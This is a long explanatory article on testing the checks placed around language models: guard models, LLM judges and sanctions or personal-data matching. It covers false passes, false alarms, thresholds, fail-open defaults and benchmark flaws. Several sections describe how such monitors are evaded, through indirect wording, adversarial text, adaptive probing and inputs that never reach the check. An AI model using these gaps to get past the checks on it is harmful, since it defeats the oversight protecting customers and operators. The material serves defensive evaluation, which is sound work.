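# Red-Teaming the Checks on Language Models: False Passes, False Alarms and Missed Entities

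## What are validation layers, and what counts as an error?

A validation layer is a set of automatic checks on the text that enters or leaves a language model. Companies add these checks when customers or staff will use the model, because on its own it may repeat a customer's account number, recommend an investment the company is not licensed to recommend, or prepare a payment to someone under financial sanctions. A check can block the text, edit it or pass it to a person. Vendors sell similar checks as "guardrails" or "content filters".

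The checks sometimes approve text that breaks the rule, block harmless text, or flag nothing because they never ran. Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail. It is one way to find these mistakes before customers or criminals do.

### One request through a bank's assistant

Suppose a bank's customer-service assistant runs on a language model with three checks around it. A customer gives her savings account number and asks to send £2,000 from the account to a builder abroad. She also asks whether she should put the rest of her savings into the bank's technology fund.

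Before the message reaches the model, a personal-data detector scans it, finds the account number and swaps it for a placeholder. The assistant then retrieves the bank's help pages on transfers and funds, and the model uses these and the message to produce a draft reply and an instruction to the payment system. Before any money moves, a matching program compares the builder's name in the instruction with a sanctions list, and if it is close enough to a listed name, the payment waits for a member of staff. The draft reply goes to a compliance check, which decides whether a text obeys a stated rule or policy. Here the rule is "no personal investment advice", so the reply may explain what the fund holds but may not tell this customer to buy it.

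The personal-data detector and the sanctions match are both entity checks, which find or verify particular things named in a text, such as people, firms or account numbers. The advice rule is harder to automate because a reply can break it without containing any particular word, and even if the advice is good. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes the same problem in clinical research software, where an assistant built to answer questions about system configuration may be asked about treatment. Its answer could breach regulatory boundaries even if it is technically correct.

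### What the checks consist of, and where they sit

Four kinds of tool do most of this checking. Fixed rules and patterns look for exact features of a text, such as a run of digits as long as an account number or a phrase on a banned list. Entity recognisers are models trained to mark the names of people, firms and places in a text, so they can find names that nobody put on a list. A guard model is a language model or classifier trained to label text as allowed or not allowed. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes one example, Llama Guard, a version of Meta's Llama 2 model that labels both users' messages and the model's replies against a list of safety categories. An LLM judge is a general language model that receives the criteria in its instructions and decides whether a text meets them, with no special training for the task.

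These categories overlap. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, sorts the guardrails into rule-based, model-based and LLM-based methods. Llama Guard, a classifier made from a language model, could fit either of the last two. Engineers choose on cost and convenience as much as on principle. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for protecting AI agents, compares four designs for checking output, including a fine-tuned classifier and a search for similar stored examples. It settles on a general language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, because it balances speed, ease of deployment and the ability to handle many different agents. The system uses the same model to check input.

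As for position, NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for the company's NeMo Guardrails library, lists five places for a check:

- on the input, before the model runs, where masking personal data is a common use;
- on retrieved documents, before the model uses them;
- on the dialogue as a whole, to keep a conversation within its permitted course;
- on actions, meaning the model's calls to other software and the results that come back;
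- on the output, before the reply reaches the user.

Input and output checks are the most common, according to NVIDIA. The bank has one of each, plus the sanctions match on the action. It doesn't check the retrieved help pages, which is reasonable as long as only the bank's own staff can edit them. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) also counts the model's own safety training, approval workflows, and monitoring and audit logs as guardrails. Those matter to the bank's overall safety, but they don't produce a verdict on a particular text as the three checks do, so the error measures below don't apply to them.

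The output check is the last chance to stop a bad reply, but many assistants weaken it by showing replies piece by piece as the model writes them. According to Microsoft's documentation, its service in this mode sends each segment as it is completed and stops when the filter detects something it should block, by which time the customer may have read half the reply.

### Four outcomes and three rates

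Suppose the bank's testers collect 200 draft replies, experts agree that exactly half contain personal investment advice, and the compliance check then processes them all. Each reply falls into one of four cells. The numbers are invented.

| | Reply breaks the rule | Reply is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Check stops it** | correct stop (80) | false alarm (5) |
| **Check approves it** | false pass (20) | correct pass (95) |

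A false pass, then, is the approval of something that the check should have stopped, and a false alarm is the stopping or flagging of something acceptable. Three rates summarise the table:

Recall = correct stops ÷ (correct stops + false passes) = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%

Precision = correct stops ÷ (correct stops + false alarms) = 80 ÷ 85 = 94%

False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes) = 5 ÷ 100 = 5%

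Recall is the share of violations that the check finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable texts that it stops. Of the three, only precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is a violation. The 94% precision would therefore fall in live use, where far fewer than half of the replies contain advice.

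The usual names for the two errors, "false positive" and "false negative", are ambiguous for compliance checks. In statistics, a positive result reports the thing sought. For a check that reports "violation", a false positive is a wrongly blocked text. Many checks report "compliant" instead, and for those a false positive is a wrongly approved text. Both conventions can occur within one system. *Persona Guardrail* compares replies with an allowlist of expected behaviour and a blocklist of prohibited behaviour, so a match on the first list indicates compliance and a match on the second indicates a violation.

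The choice of convention changes the recall and false-positive rate that a developer reports for the same check. If "compliant" is the positive result, the check in the table has a recall of 95%, because it approves 95 of the 100 acceptable replies, and a false-positive rate of 20%. If "violation" is the positive result, its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 5%. A buyer who reads "95% recall" on a data sheet and assumes the check catches 95% of violations will let through four times as many violations as expected.

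Everyday usage mostly follows the "violation" convention. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's support site, a developer complained that the filter had blocked a harmless French sentence about addressing users formally or informally, labeling it sexual content of medium severity. If the complaint is accurate, this was a false alarm. The terms "false pass" and "false alarm" each keep the same meaning whichever result a check counts as positive.

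### Moving the threshold

Most checks produce a score before they produce a verdict. The threshold is the score above which the check raises an alert, and whoever operates the check can usually move it. Say that the bank's compliance check gives eight draft replies the following scores, from 0 (surely acceptable) to 1 (surely advice):

| Draft reply | Breaks the rule? | Score | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.70 |
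|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the customer to buy a named fund | yes | 0.94 | correct stop | correct stop | correct stop |
| Tells the customer when to sell | yes | 0.81 | correct stop | correct stop | correct stop |
| Calls one fund the better fit for her | yes | 0.58 | correct stop | correct stop | false pass |
| Hints at a choice through a story about another saver | yes | 0.33 | correct stop | false pass | false pass |
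| Declines to advise and explains why | no | 0.66 | false alarm | false alarm | correct pass |
| Explains how shares differ from bonds | no | 0.41 | false alarm | correct pass | correct pass |
| Quotes a published savings rate | no | 0.12 | correct pass | correct pass | correct pass |
| Gives branch opening hours | no | 0.03 | correct pass | correct pass | correct pass |

At a threshold of 0.30, the check catches every violation (100% recall) but also blocks half of the acceptable replies. At 0.50, recall drops to 75% and the false-alarm rate to 25%. At 0.70, the check raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100%, but it lets half of the violations through to customers.

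No threshold classifies all eight replies correctly. The polite refusal to advise scores higher than two replies that do advise, perhaps because it uses many investment terms, and moving the threshold doesn't change that order. To do better, the bank would need a check that ranks the replies differently, which means a different model, different training data or a clearer rule.

Commercial services offer the same choice in coarser steps. Microsoft rates the severity of text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). By default, it blocks medium and high in both users' messages and the model's replies. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The bank might accept many false alarms from the sanctions match, because one false pass can break the law, but far fewer from the advice check, because each false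 alarm leaves a customer without an answer.

### Four routes to suppression

The error table includes only items on which a check has given a verdict. Suppression is a broader failure, in which a check produces no effective alert, and it can happen in four ways.

A problem can go unreported because its score is too low. The reply that hints at a fund through another saver's story scores 0.33, so a threshold of 0.50 doesn't flag it. This is the only route to an unreported problem that appears in the table, where it counts as an ordinary false pass.

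An item may also never reach the check. Microsoft's *Content filtering* (October 2024) says the company's filter does not apply to Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. The same document describes a check for malicious instructions hidden in documents, which requires the developer to mark which part of the input is a document. At the bank, a customer might attach a letter as an image, and a detector that processes only typed text could not find the account number in it.

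Starling, a British app-based bank, is a large real-world example, although its screening system did not use a language model. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, reports that from July 2017 a configuration error made the system compare individual customers only with sanctioned people who had UK citizenship or residency. These were 39 of the 3,088 people on the official list, or about 1.3%. Between 1 July 2022 and 30 January 2023, the system raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers. After Starling corrected the error and rescreened its 3.5 million active customers, the system raised about 48,000 alerts. An alert is only a possible match, and most of these may well have been false alarms, but the bank established that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account. Starling had kept no figures on alert volumes,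 which would have revealed the seven months without alerts. The FCA fined the bank £28.96 million for the screening error and other failings.

The third route is a check that fails to run. Engineers must decide in advance whether the system then blocks the request ("fails closed") or lets it through ("fails open"). Microsoft's service fails open, according to its 2024 documentation. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the response carries the normal success code. An error message inside the response records that no filtering took place, so a developer who does not look for it will not know. Defaults can differ within one product. According to Fiddler, a vendor of monitoring software, its guardrail by default blocks the request if the service is unreachable, but lets it through if the service responds and one of its internal detectors times out.

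Finally, a check can raise a correct alert that a person or another program then clears. Even a sanctions check with perfect recall achieves little if a tired reviewer closes the one correct alert along with 200 false ones. In a 2021 review of six of Britain's newer retail banks, the FCA found inconsistent or inadequate reasons for discounting alerts from transaction monitoring. At Starling, staff who handled sanctions alerts had only a general procedure, which did not explain what a screening alert was or how to deal with one.

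### Red-teaming and benchmarking

The 200 replies in the error table are a small benchmark, which is a fixed set of labelled texts on which testers run a check and compute its rates. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow a fair comparison between two checks or two versions of one check, but they contain only the mistakes that somebody thought to include.

Red-teamers search for inputs that a check misjudges. They often work adaptively, using each result to choose the next input. If the check scores one phrasing of advice at 0.81 and rejects it, the tester tries others until one passes or time runs out. A red team that gets a false pass in 30 of 100 attempts does not show that the check misses 30% of violations in ordinary traffic, because ordinary customers do not search for gaps and a more skilful team might have got 60. Similarly, 98% recall on a benchmark is weak evidence of how long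 the check would withstand someone who keeps trying.

The two methods inform each other. Zhou proposes an exploration stage, in which people or programs look for failures, and then a consolidation stage, in which the team turns selected failures into repeatable test cases. The team adds these to a regression suite, a stored set of past failures and ordinary cases that it reruns after every change, such as when the supplier updates the model or the bank rewrites the model's instructions.

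Testers who send their texts straight to the check, in either method, measure only its judgement. Three of the four routes to suppression lie outside that judgement, and to find them a tester has to go through the whole system as a customer would. Starling had no record of ever testing its sanctions screening. One trial customer with the details of any of the 3,049 people the system was ignoring would have exposed the fault by producing no alert.

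## Why do trained compliance classifiers pass text that breaks the rules?

Starling's filter let a sanctioned person through because it skipped most of the sanctions list. A guard model can receive a whole text and still approve a violation, and most of the reasons come from how its developers trained it.

### How developers build a guard model

Alibaba's Qwen team describes the process in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of guard models that anyone can download. The team started from a written policy with nine categories of unwanted content, including violence, personal information and copyright violation, and three possible verdicts: safe, unsafe and controversial. "Controversial" is for text that some companies would allow and others would not.

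The team then assembled 1.19 million labelled examples. People labelled some of them, and language models wrote others to fit the policy's categories. To stop the guard from treating innocent phrases as warning signs, the team paired unsafe requests with safe ones in similar words, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. Where an example had no label, several Qwen models voted on one. Against a sample that people had labelled, these votes reached an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, which many papers multiply by 100:

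F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

At that level, several in every hundred labels could still be wrong.

A guard is a general language model trained to reproduce the labels on example texts. It receives the policy, the conversation and an instruction to give a verdict. Before answering, it assigns a probability to each word it might write, so an operator can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and set a threshold on it. The mix of training examples also affects the score, so developers partly determine how tolerant a guard is before an operator sets the threshold. When the Qwen team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the guard began to pass borderline texts that it had previously blocked.

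### Rules that the policy leaves out

None of Qwen3Guard's nine categories covers personal investment advice. If the bank installed the guard unchanged, the guard would pass a reply that recommends the technology fund, and that would be correct under Qwen3Guard's policy. To catch such replies, the bank would have to train a guard on its own rule or give the rule to an LLM judge, which also makes errors.

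In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested guards on rules that organisations have written. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including finance, law and cybersecurity, and used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules. For each rule, they had language models with weak safety training write texts that break it, then had these rewritten into acceptable texts on the same topics. The test set has more than 100,000 examples, about half of them violations. The table gives the recall, in percent, of five of the 19 guards they tested.

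| Guard | Messaging platforms | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 81.6 | 86.0 | 74.3 | 90.0 |
| WildGuard (Allen AI) | 85.1 | 77.1 | 63.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 54.8 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 75.9 |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 27.9 | 53.0 | 33.1 | 79.7 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 12.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Microsoft's service scored zero on finance mostly because insider trading fits none of its four categories. But the guards also missed many violations on more familiar topics. In the social media domain, the 19 guards averaged 70.1% precision but only 47.9% recall. The researchers also added text designed to mislead the guards to violations that the five strongest had all caught. The share that got through ranged from 19.8% for WildGuard to 92.8% for Granite Guardian 5B.

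The scores in the table are for violations that a language model wrote on request, which may be tidier than what customers and assistants write. The finance rules also cover fraud, insider trading and money laundering. A guard that does well on those could still miss every piece of unlicensed advice, so the bank would need its own test.

Sometimes a policy leaves out a whole kind of situation. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) audited 174 categories in 17 safety taxonomies, benchmarks and policy frameworks. Only 15 concern the user's own situation, and none of those covers ongoing harm by another person. All 14 of Llama Guard's categories concern the content of the model's output. If a child describes violence at home, or a bank customer mentions that a relative is forcing her to send money, the guard has nothing to flag because neither has broken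 a rule.

### Labels that disagree

Two groups can both set out to label "unsafe" text and still draw the line in different places. The Qwen team's own results show how far apart public test sets are. With "controversial" counted as unsafe, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 90.8 on a test set called Aegis and 68.3 on one from OpenAI. With "controversial" counted as safe, the scores were 76.3 and 80.7. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and a rough measure of its size.)

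*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 English prompts from four public collections, 43,393 of them labelled unsafe. Qwen3Guard had the best recall, 83.97%, when its "controversial" verdicts were counted as unsafe. If they had been counted as safe, its recall would have been 46.75% and it would have ranked tenth. The stricter setting also flagged about 46% of the prompts labelled safe.

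Larger guards did no better. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, found 33.3% of the unsafe prompts, and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS Safeguard found 24.9%. Across all 14 guards, the correlation between size and recall was 0.21, which could easily be chance (p = 0.48). The guards differ in maker, policy and training data, and those differences could mask a real effect of size.

Kang and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion version, 0.485 against 0.423. This is a poor argument for small guards, because the small model's precision works out at about 50% in every domain. Half of the test set is violations, so random guessing would have about the same precision.

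The recall figures of Harsh and colleagues also depend on some doubtful labels. The RealToxicityPrompts collection supplied 67,521 of the samples, including every safe one. Its labels come from an automatic toxicity scorer that rated both the prompt and the text that followed it, and the researchers averaged the two scores. The guards received only the prompt, so some of the "missed" violations may be harmless openings to offensive sentences. On the 11,553 samples that people had labelled, Qwen3Guard's recall was 94.8% and Llama Guard's 63.1%. Qwen3Guard therefore still ranks above Llama Guard, but the exact rates are not a reliable guide to what a company would see in use.

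Developers run into the same problem when they review their own guards' errors. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces another guard, attributes a substantial share of the guard's apparent mistakes to ambiguous or wrong labels. This explanation is plausible, but it also favors the developer. A guard can also miss unsafe text on one test and mostly block safe text on another. When Harsh and colleagues tested the smaller version of Google's ShieldGemma, it missed 54.5% of unsafe prompts. In *TRACE* (2026), a test built around models that reason before they answer, the ShieldGemma guards mostly erred by blocking safe text.

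### Blunt and indirect wording

Even a guard trained on the right rule and accurate labels can depend too much on how openly a text states its purpose. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested guards on robot instructions that only implied harm. Human annotators recognised the harmful intent in 82% of them, but the guards flagged at most 6%. According to the paper, this is probably because developers trained these guards for chat, where people who want something harmful usually ask for it outright.

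*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found evidence that Qwen3Guard's verdicts depend on internal signals of explicit wording. The guard caught only 26% of the requests in the study. The researchers measured how its internal activity differed between less and more explicit wordings, then added that difference while the guard processed a request, without changing the text. Adding a small amount raised the share of flagged requests to 57%, and adding more raised it to 91%. A random change of the same size left the share between 26% and 28%. This is one experiment on one guard, but it tests the cause directly, which a benchmark score cannot do.

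Polish classifiers have a similar weakness. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) compared their own classifier with an existing one, Sójka, on a cyberbullying test. At its default threshold, Sójka barely reacted to bullying without slurs, so its F1 was only 0.088. A better threshold raised its F1 to 0.438.

Harsh and colleagues similarly suspect that Llama Guard relies on keyword matching, because it missed 18.9% of violations in "explicit" categories and 83.0% in "implicit" ones. However, the second figure appears to be the average for harassment, threats and profanity, and profanity is among the easiest things for a keyword matcher to find. A policy that tolerates swearing would better explain the missed profanity.

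### Thin training data

Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English make up 48.5% of its training data, and all the languages outside the top 13 together account for 5.6%. The team used machine translation to fill some of the gaps, which seems to have worked fairly well. By the team's own measurements, the largest version had an F1 of 92.1 on English prompts and averaged 83.9 over 30 less common languages. On the same test, WildGuard's F1 fell from 93.9 in English to 17.3 in Arabic.

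Using one threshold for all languages can also cause errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested several checks on hate speech that avoids open slurs and on harmless text that resembles it. A trained toxicity classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.5 failed in different ways in different languages, because the same score did not mean the same thing in each. A keyword list missed all of the Arabic hate speech, because it contained few useful Arabic terms, and flagged 52.7% of the harmless English texts.

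Classifiers also do worse on rare categories. The guards that Kang and colleagues tested on Instagram's rules had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. New versions don't always improve in every category. Llama Guard's average F1 on these rules rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, but its score for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and the fourth.

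Some of these misses are easy to fix. Górski and colleagues trained their classifier mostly on statements and then tested it on commands. It still ranked violations well but gave them much lower scores, so many fell below the threshold. Rescaling the scores fixed this. But rescaling requires safe examples as well as violations. The researchers first fitted their thresholds on a set in which 97% of the texts were requests for help with crime, and the classifier then flagged every safe text as crime.

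### Too little context, or too much

The reply "Yes, I'd go with that one" is investment advice if the customer has just asked which fund to buy, but harmless if she has asked which branch is nearer. A compliance check that receives only the reply can't distinguish the two cases. Kang and colleagues found that most guards do better with more of the exchange. On code, 12 of 14 had a higher F1 for conversations than for single statements, and on cybersecurity, 13 of 14 did.

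But adding unrelated text can do harm. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) gave guards harmless Wikipedia documents along with the text to check, much as the bank's assistant retrieves help pages. The documents pushed verdicts towards "safe", which reduced false alarms on safe questions but also made the guards miss unsafe content. The bank might do best to give its check the customer's question without the help pages, and it should test both arrangements.

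### The fall on unseen prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, mostly requests presented as business, research or customer-service matters. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while that of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points. Young concludes that buyers should judge guards mainly by how well they generalise.

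Accuracy is a bad measure for this comparison because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard that approves almost everything will have decent accuracy on the public set and very low accuracy on the new one, even if its recall is the same on both. The last two columns below are estimates of recall from Young's published rates, assuming each guard flags harmless prompts at the same rate in both sets. The estimates are rough, partly because the paper's counts by source add up to 1,545.

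| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

Llama Guard's 26-point fall almost disappears, but Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did get much worse. Granite performed consistently but poorly, stopping about half of the harmful prompts in both sets.

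Young suspects contamination, meaning that the public test prompts were in the training data and the guards had in effect memorised the answers. Górski and colleagues found contamination in their own training data, which contained 899 of the 900 texts in a public Polish test set. They discarded their classifier's F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe text on that set. They had added the texts themselves, as one source among many, and noticed only when they checked. Their check looked for exact matches, so it would miss a lightly reworded copy, and they could not audit the training data of Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard.

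A fall in scores is much weaker evidence of memorisation than an audit. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a detector that scored an F1 of 1.000 on a test set overlapping with public data and 0.000 on an unseen one, and attributes the drop to memorisation. But the second set may have posed a different task, since a detector built to spot attempts to override a model's instructions would not necessarily flag a plain harmful request.

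Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination, because the new prompts may just be harder. Qwen3Guard's estimated 30% is close to the 26% recall in the experiment on explicitness, so indirect wording might explain the entire drop. Young also considered what would get through when writing the prompts, and there are only 145 of them, so the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

The labels may also be a cause. The new set includes a question about which household chemicals one should never mix, and a plea for a late refund after a death in the family. The paper's error rates imply that a guard should have refused both. The first asks for ordinary safety advice, and the second breaks a shop's returns policy that no guard in the study was trained to enforce. Young's annotators agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they could all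 have applied a stricter rule than the guards' developers did.

A better experiment would vary the prompts' novelty and bluntness separately, using new prompts as blunt as the public ones and public prompts reworded to be indirect. If Qwen3Guard caught the new blunt prompts as reliably as the public ones, memorisation could not be the main explanation.

### Replies without a verdict

In some of the errors Young counted, the guard model made no judgement. A guard model of this kind writes text, and another program must find the verdict in that text. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly stopped 49.9% of the harmful prompts and expressly approved only 12.5%. The remaining 37.6% presumably produced no verdict that Young's program could read. Granite answered the request as a chatbot would in 11.1% of its responses, and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did so in 13.6%.

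With the same guard and the same replies, Granite's false-pass rate on these prompts is 12.5% if the bank's system blocks the text when it finds no verdict, and about 50% if it blocks only when it finds the word "unsafe".

Testers can make this mistake too. *Unread or Unenforced* (2026) describes a guard that writes two line breaks before its verdict. A test program that looked for the verdict in the first position reported that the guard blocked nothing, when it blocked almost everything. The researchers now check that "safe" and "unsafe" together hold nearly all the probability at the position they read, and treat anything else as a formatting fault. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026), a small study with 50 security-log examples, found that an evaluation script can misread a model's replies and still finish and report an accuracy figure. Someone noticed the fault only after comparing the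 raw replies with what the script was written to handle. Harsh and colleagues left error replies out of their counts, so a guard that often failed to answer would not have ranked lower for it.

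## When a language model judges compliance, what makes it approve wrongly?

Unlike Qwen3Guard, an LLM judge can apply the bank's advice rule without retraining, and the bank can quickly reword the rule if it is unclear. But the judge's verdict also depends on everything else it receives.

### What goes into a verdict

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies, define a judge as a function:

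R = P(X, C)

P is the language model, X the text or texts to judge, C the context and R the result. A judge can rate one text, compare two or rank many. A compliance check rates one, and R is a label such as "complies" or "breaks the rule". The context lumps together several things that go wrong in different ways, so for compliance it helps to separate them:

verdict = judge(rule, text, evidence, output format)

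| Input | At the bank | How it can cause a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | "no personal investment advice" | The wording is loose, or the judge applies a rule meant for another situation |
| Text | the draft reply, with or without the conversation | Part of the violation lies in replies that the judge does not receive |
| Evidence | help pages and fund documents | The judge cannot tell that a figure is wrong |
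| Output format | one of two labels, with a reason | The program that reads the judge's answer finds no verdict and lets the reply through |

### Advice spread over several replies

Suppose the customer asks what the bank's three funds hold, and the assistant lists their holdings and past returns. She mentions that she is 61, retires in two years and couldn't cope with a big loss. The assistant replies that people close to retirement often hold more bonds and fewer shares. She then asks which of the three funds is mostly bonds, and the assistant names the income fund and explains how to open it in the app.

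A judge that receives one reply at a time will probably approve every reply. The list of holdings is factual, the remark about retirement is commonplace, and the name of the fund answers a factual question. But over the conversation, the assistant has learned the user's age, plans and fear of losses, and has led her to one product. A compliance officer could well call that personal advice.

The bank should give the judge the whole conversation and write the rule to cover all of it, for example: "Taken together, the replies must not steer this customer to a product on the basis of her circumstances." If the rule says only that "the reply must not contain personal investment advice", the judge may still approve the last reply, which contains none when taken literally. The judge also has to run before each reply goes out, so that it can stop the one that completes the advice. Kang and colleagues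 found that most guards do better with more of the exchange, which indirectly supports the longer input. How much rewording the rule helps is unknown.

The bank's testers could check this with pairs of conversations. In the first, the customer describes her circumstances and then asks which fund is mostly bonds. In the second, she asks only that question. The assistant's final reply is the same in both, but the judge should block it only in the first.

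### Matching each reply to its rule

A company usually has many rules, and different ones apply as a conversation moves on. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLIBENCH*, tested judges in this situation, using simulated calls to airlines, insurers and healthcare companies. They began with guidelines from real companies. Some apply throughout a call, some set out the steps of a task such as booking a flight, and some apply only on a condition, such as a request for a human agent. Language models then wrote more guidelines in the same style.

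The researchers planted violations by changing the simulated assistant's instructions. For each dialogue, they replaced 30% of the steps with versions that contradicted the originals, and half of the time they also replaced a conditional rule. Another model played a customer who steered the call towards the altered rules, and a third recorded which rule governed each reply. A reply governed by an altered rule counted as a violation. The judge then received the finished dialogue with the original guidelines. For every reply, it had to name the governing rule and decide whether the reply broke it.

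The 318 dialogues average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. The ranges below run across the three industries.

| Judge | Violations flagged | Acceptable replies with verdict and rule both right | Dialogues right throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 88–92% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 92–93% | 28–47% |
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 83–90% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26–32% | 44–49% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B after extra training | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

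The first column shows recall. The last column looks worse than it is because a single mistake makes the whole dialogue count as wrong. If errors were independent, a judge that handled 96% of turns correctly would get a 17-turn dialogue entirely right only half the time. The last column is also the only one that measures whether the judge named the broken rule.

The researchers reviewed GPT-5's errors by hand. In 180 of the 256 violations it missed, it had matched the reply to the wrong guideline, typically one for another step of the task that the reply resembled. In 41 it accepted something close to what the guideline required, and in 33 it overlooked evidence such as a missing request for a document. It also wrongly flagged acceptable replies, often by inventing requirements, such as that the assistant must use a guideline's exact words.

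The last row of the table shows a small model that Yang and colleagues trained further on 1,400 airline examples, with explanations written by GPT-5. This roughly tripled its recall, even for insurance and healthcare, which were not in the training data. However, the same procedure produced both the training examples and the test, so the model may partly have learned what this kind of planted violation looks like. A bank that worries about a single rule could more simply give the judge only that rule, so that there is no other guideline to confuse it with, though the researchers did not test this.

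The benchmark's labels also depend largely on language models. During generation, several models voted on whether each reply followed its instruction, original or altered, and the assistant rewrote any reply that failed. One human expert then checked samples of 100 decisions each, all from the airline dialogues. The expert agreed with the models on 95 of the votes about whether a reply followed its instruction. For the altered rules, the expert agreed on 97 decisions about whether the assistant's behaviour had really changed and on 84 about whether the new reply broke the original rule.

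The 84 is less reassuring than it sounds. To make the test hard, the researchers kept an altered rule only if a model failed to notice that the resulting reply was a violation. If the expert agreed with the model in those cases, there was no violation, and the benchmark's label is wrong. The paper doesn't report how many of the agreements were on alterations it kept rather than ones it discarded. One of its published examples is also disputable. A guideline tells the assistant to transfer callers with a damaged wheelchair to "a human agent or claims workflow". The assistant started an automated claim, GPT-5 accepted this as a claims workflow, and the benchmark counts that as a missed violation. Some of the 5–9% of violations that Gemini 3 Pro missed may be similarly disputable.

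### Judging without the evidence

A user asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give enough information to answer. A judge that received only this reply approved it all three times. When the judge also received the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a price per square foot.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) used seven public datasets and varied only what a judge received. In one experiment, having the source document mattered far more than which judge was used. Three judges assessed 1,100 claims that people had already compared with a source document. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of correct texts that the judge leaves alone, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7%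 without the document, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did worse without the document than Gemini did with it.

Missing evidence causes false alarms as well as false passes. On the same claims, giving the judge the document cut the share of supported claims it wrongly flagged from 43% to 15%. Together with the balanced accuracies, this implies that recall rose from about 58% to about 72%, so the judge still passed more than a quarter of the unsupported claims.

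The benefit of giving the judge the source text also varies by task. It was small for dialogues and summaries of long documents, and on two sets of translations out of English, adding the source made the judge worse. Three judges are too few to establish that no model could make up for missing evidence. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company called Hosho, wrote down 83 predictions in advance and tested 81. Of those, 32 reached the target they had set, although the predictions comparing judges with and without the source mostly held up.

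The judge may not have been given the rules it is meant to enforce. Many assistants receive their rules in a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user does not see, and a developer may forget to pass these on to the judge. The omission does more harm if the system sends the judge's complaints back to the assistant and asks for a new draft. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 300 replies that had to meet requirements such as a given length or format. When the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements, one rewrite lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. Simply telling the assistant to revise, with no judge, raised it by 5.9 points. Complaints from a judge with the full instructions raised it by 4.8 points, so that judge was no better here than a plain request to revise, though a different judge model with the same information gained 7.1 points. Before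 it lets any judge order rewrites, the bank should compare the results with those of a plain second draft.

### Checking an answer against its source

The bank's assistant writes replies from help pages, so one useful check is whether the names and figures in a reply match the page. If the page lists a £15 fee for a transfer abroad and the draft gives it as £5, no judge can spot the error from the draft alone, because £5 is a plausible fee.

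An ordinary program can do part of the checking by extracting every name and number from the reply and looking for each in the source. This would catch the £5, but it would miss a number from the source applied to the wrong thing, such as "takes 15 working days". It would also raise a false alarm if the assistant correctly worked out that two transfers cost £30. A fuller check splits the reply into claims, finds the source sentences closest to each, and uses a model to judge whether they support the claim.

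Kumar and colleagues tested several ways of supplying the source and counted false alarms per error-free answer. The counts are high because a judge can flag one answer several times and the researchers pooled three runs.

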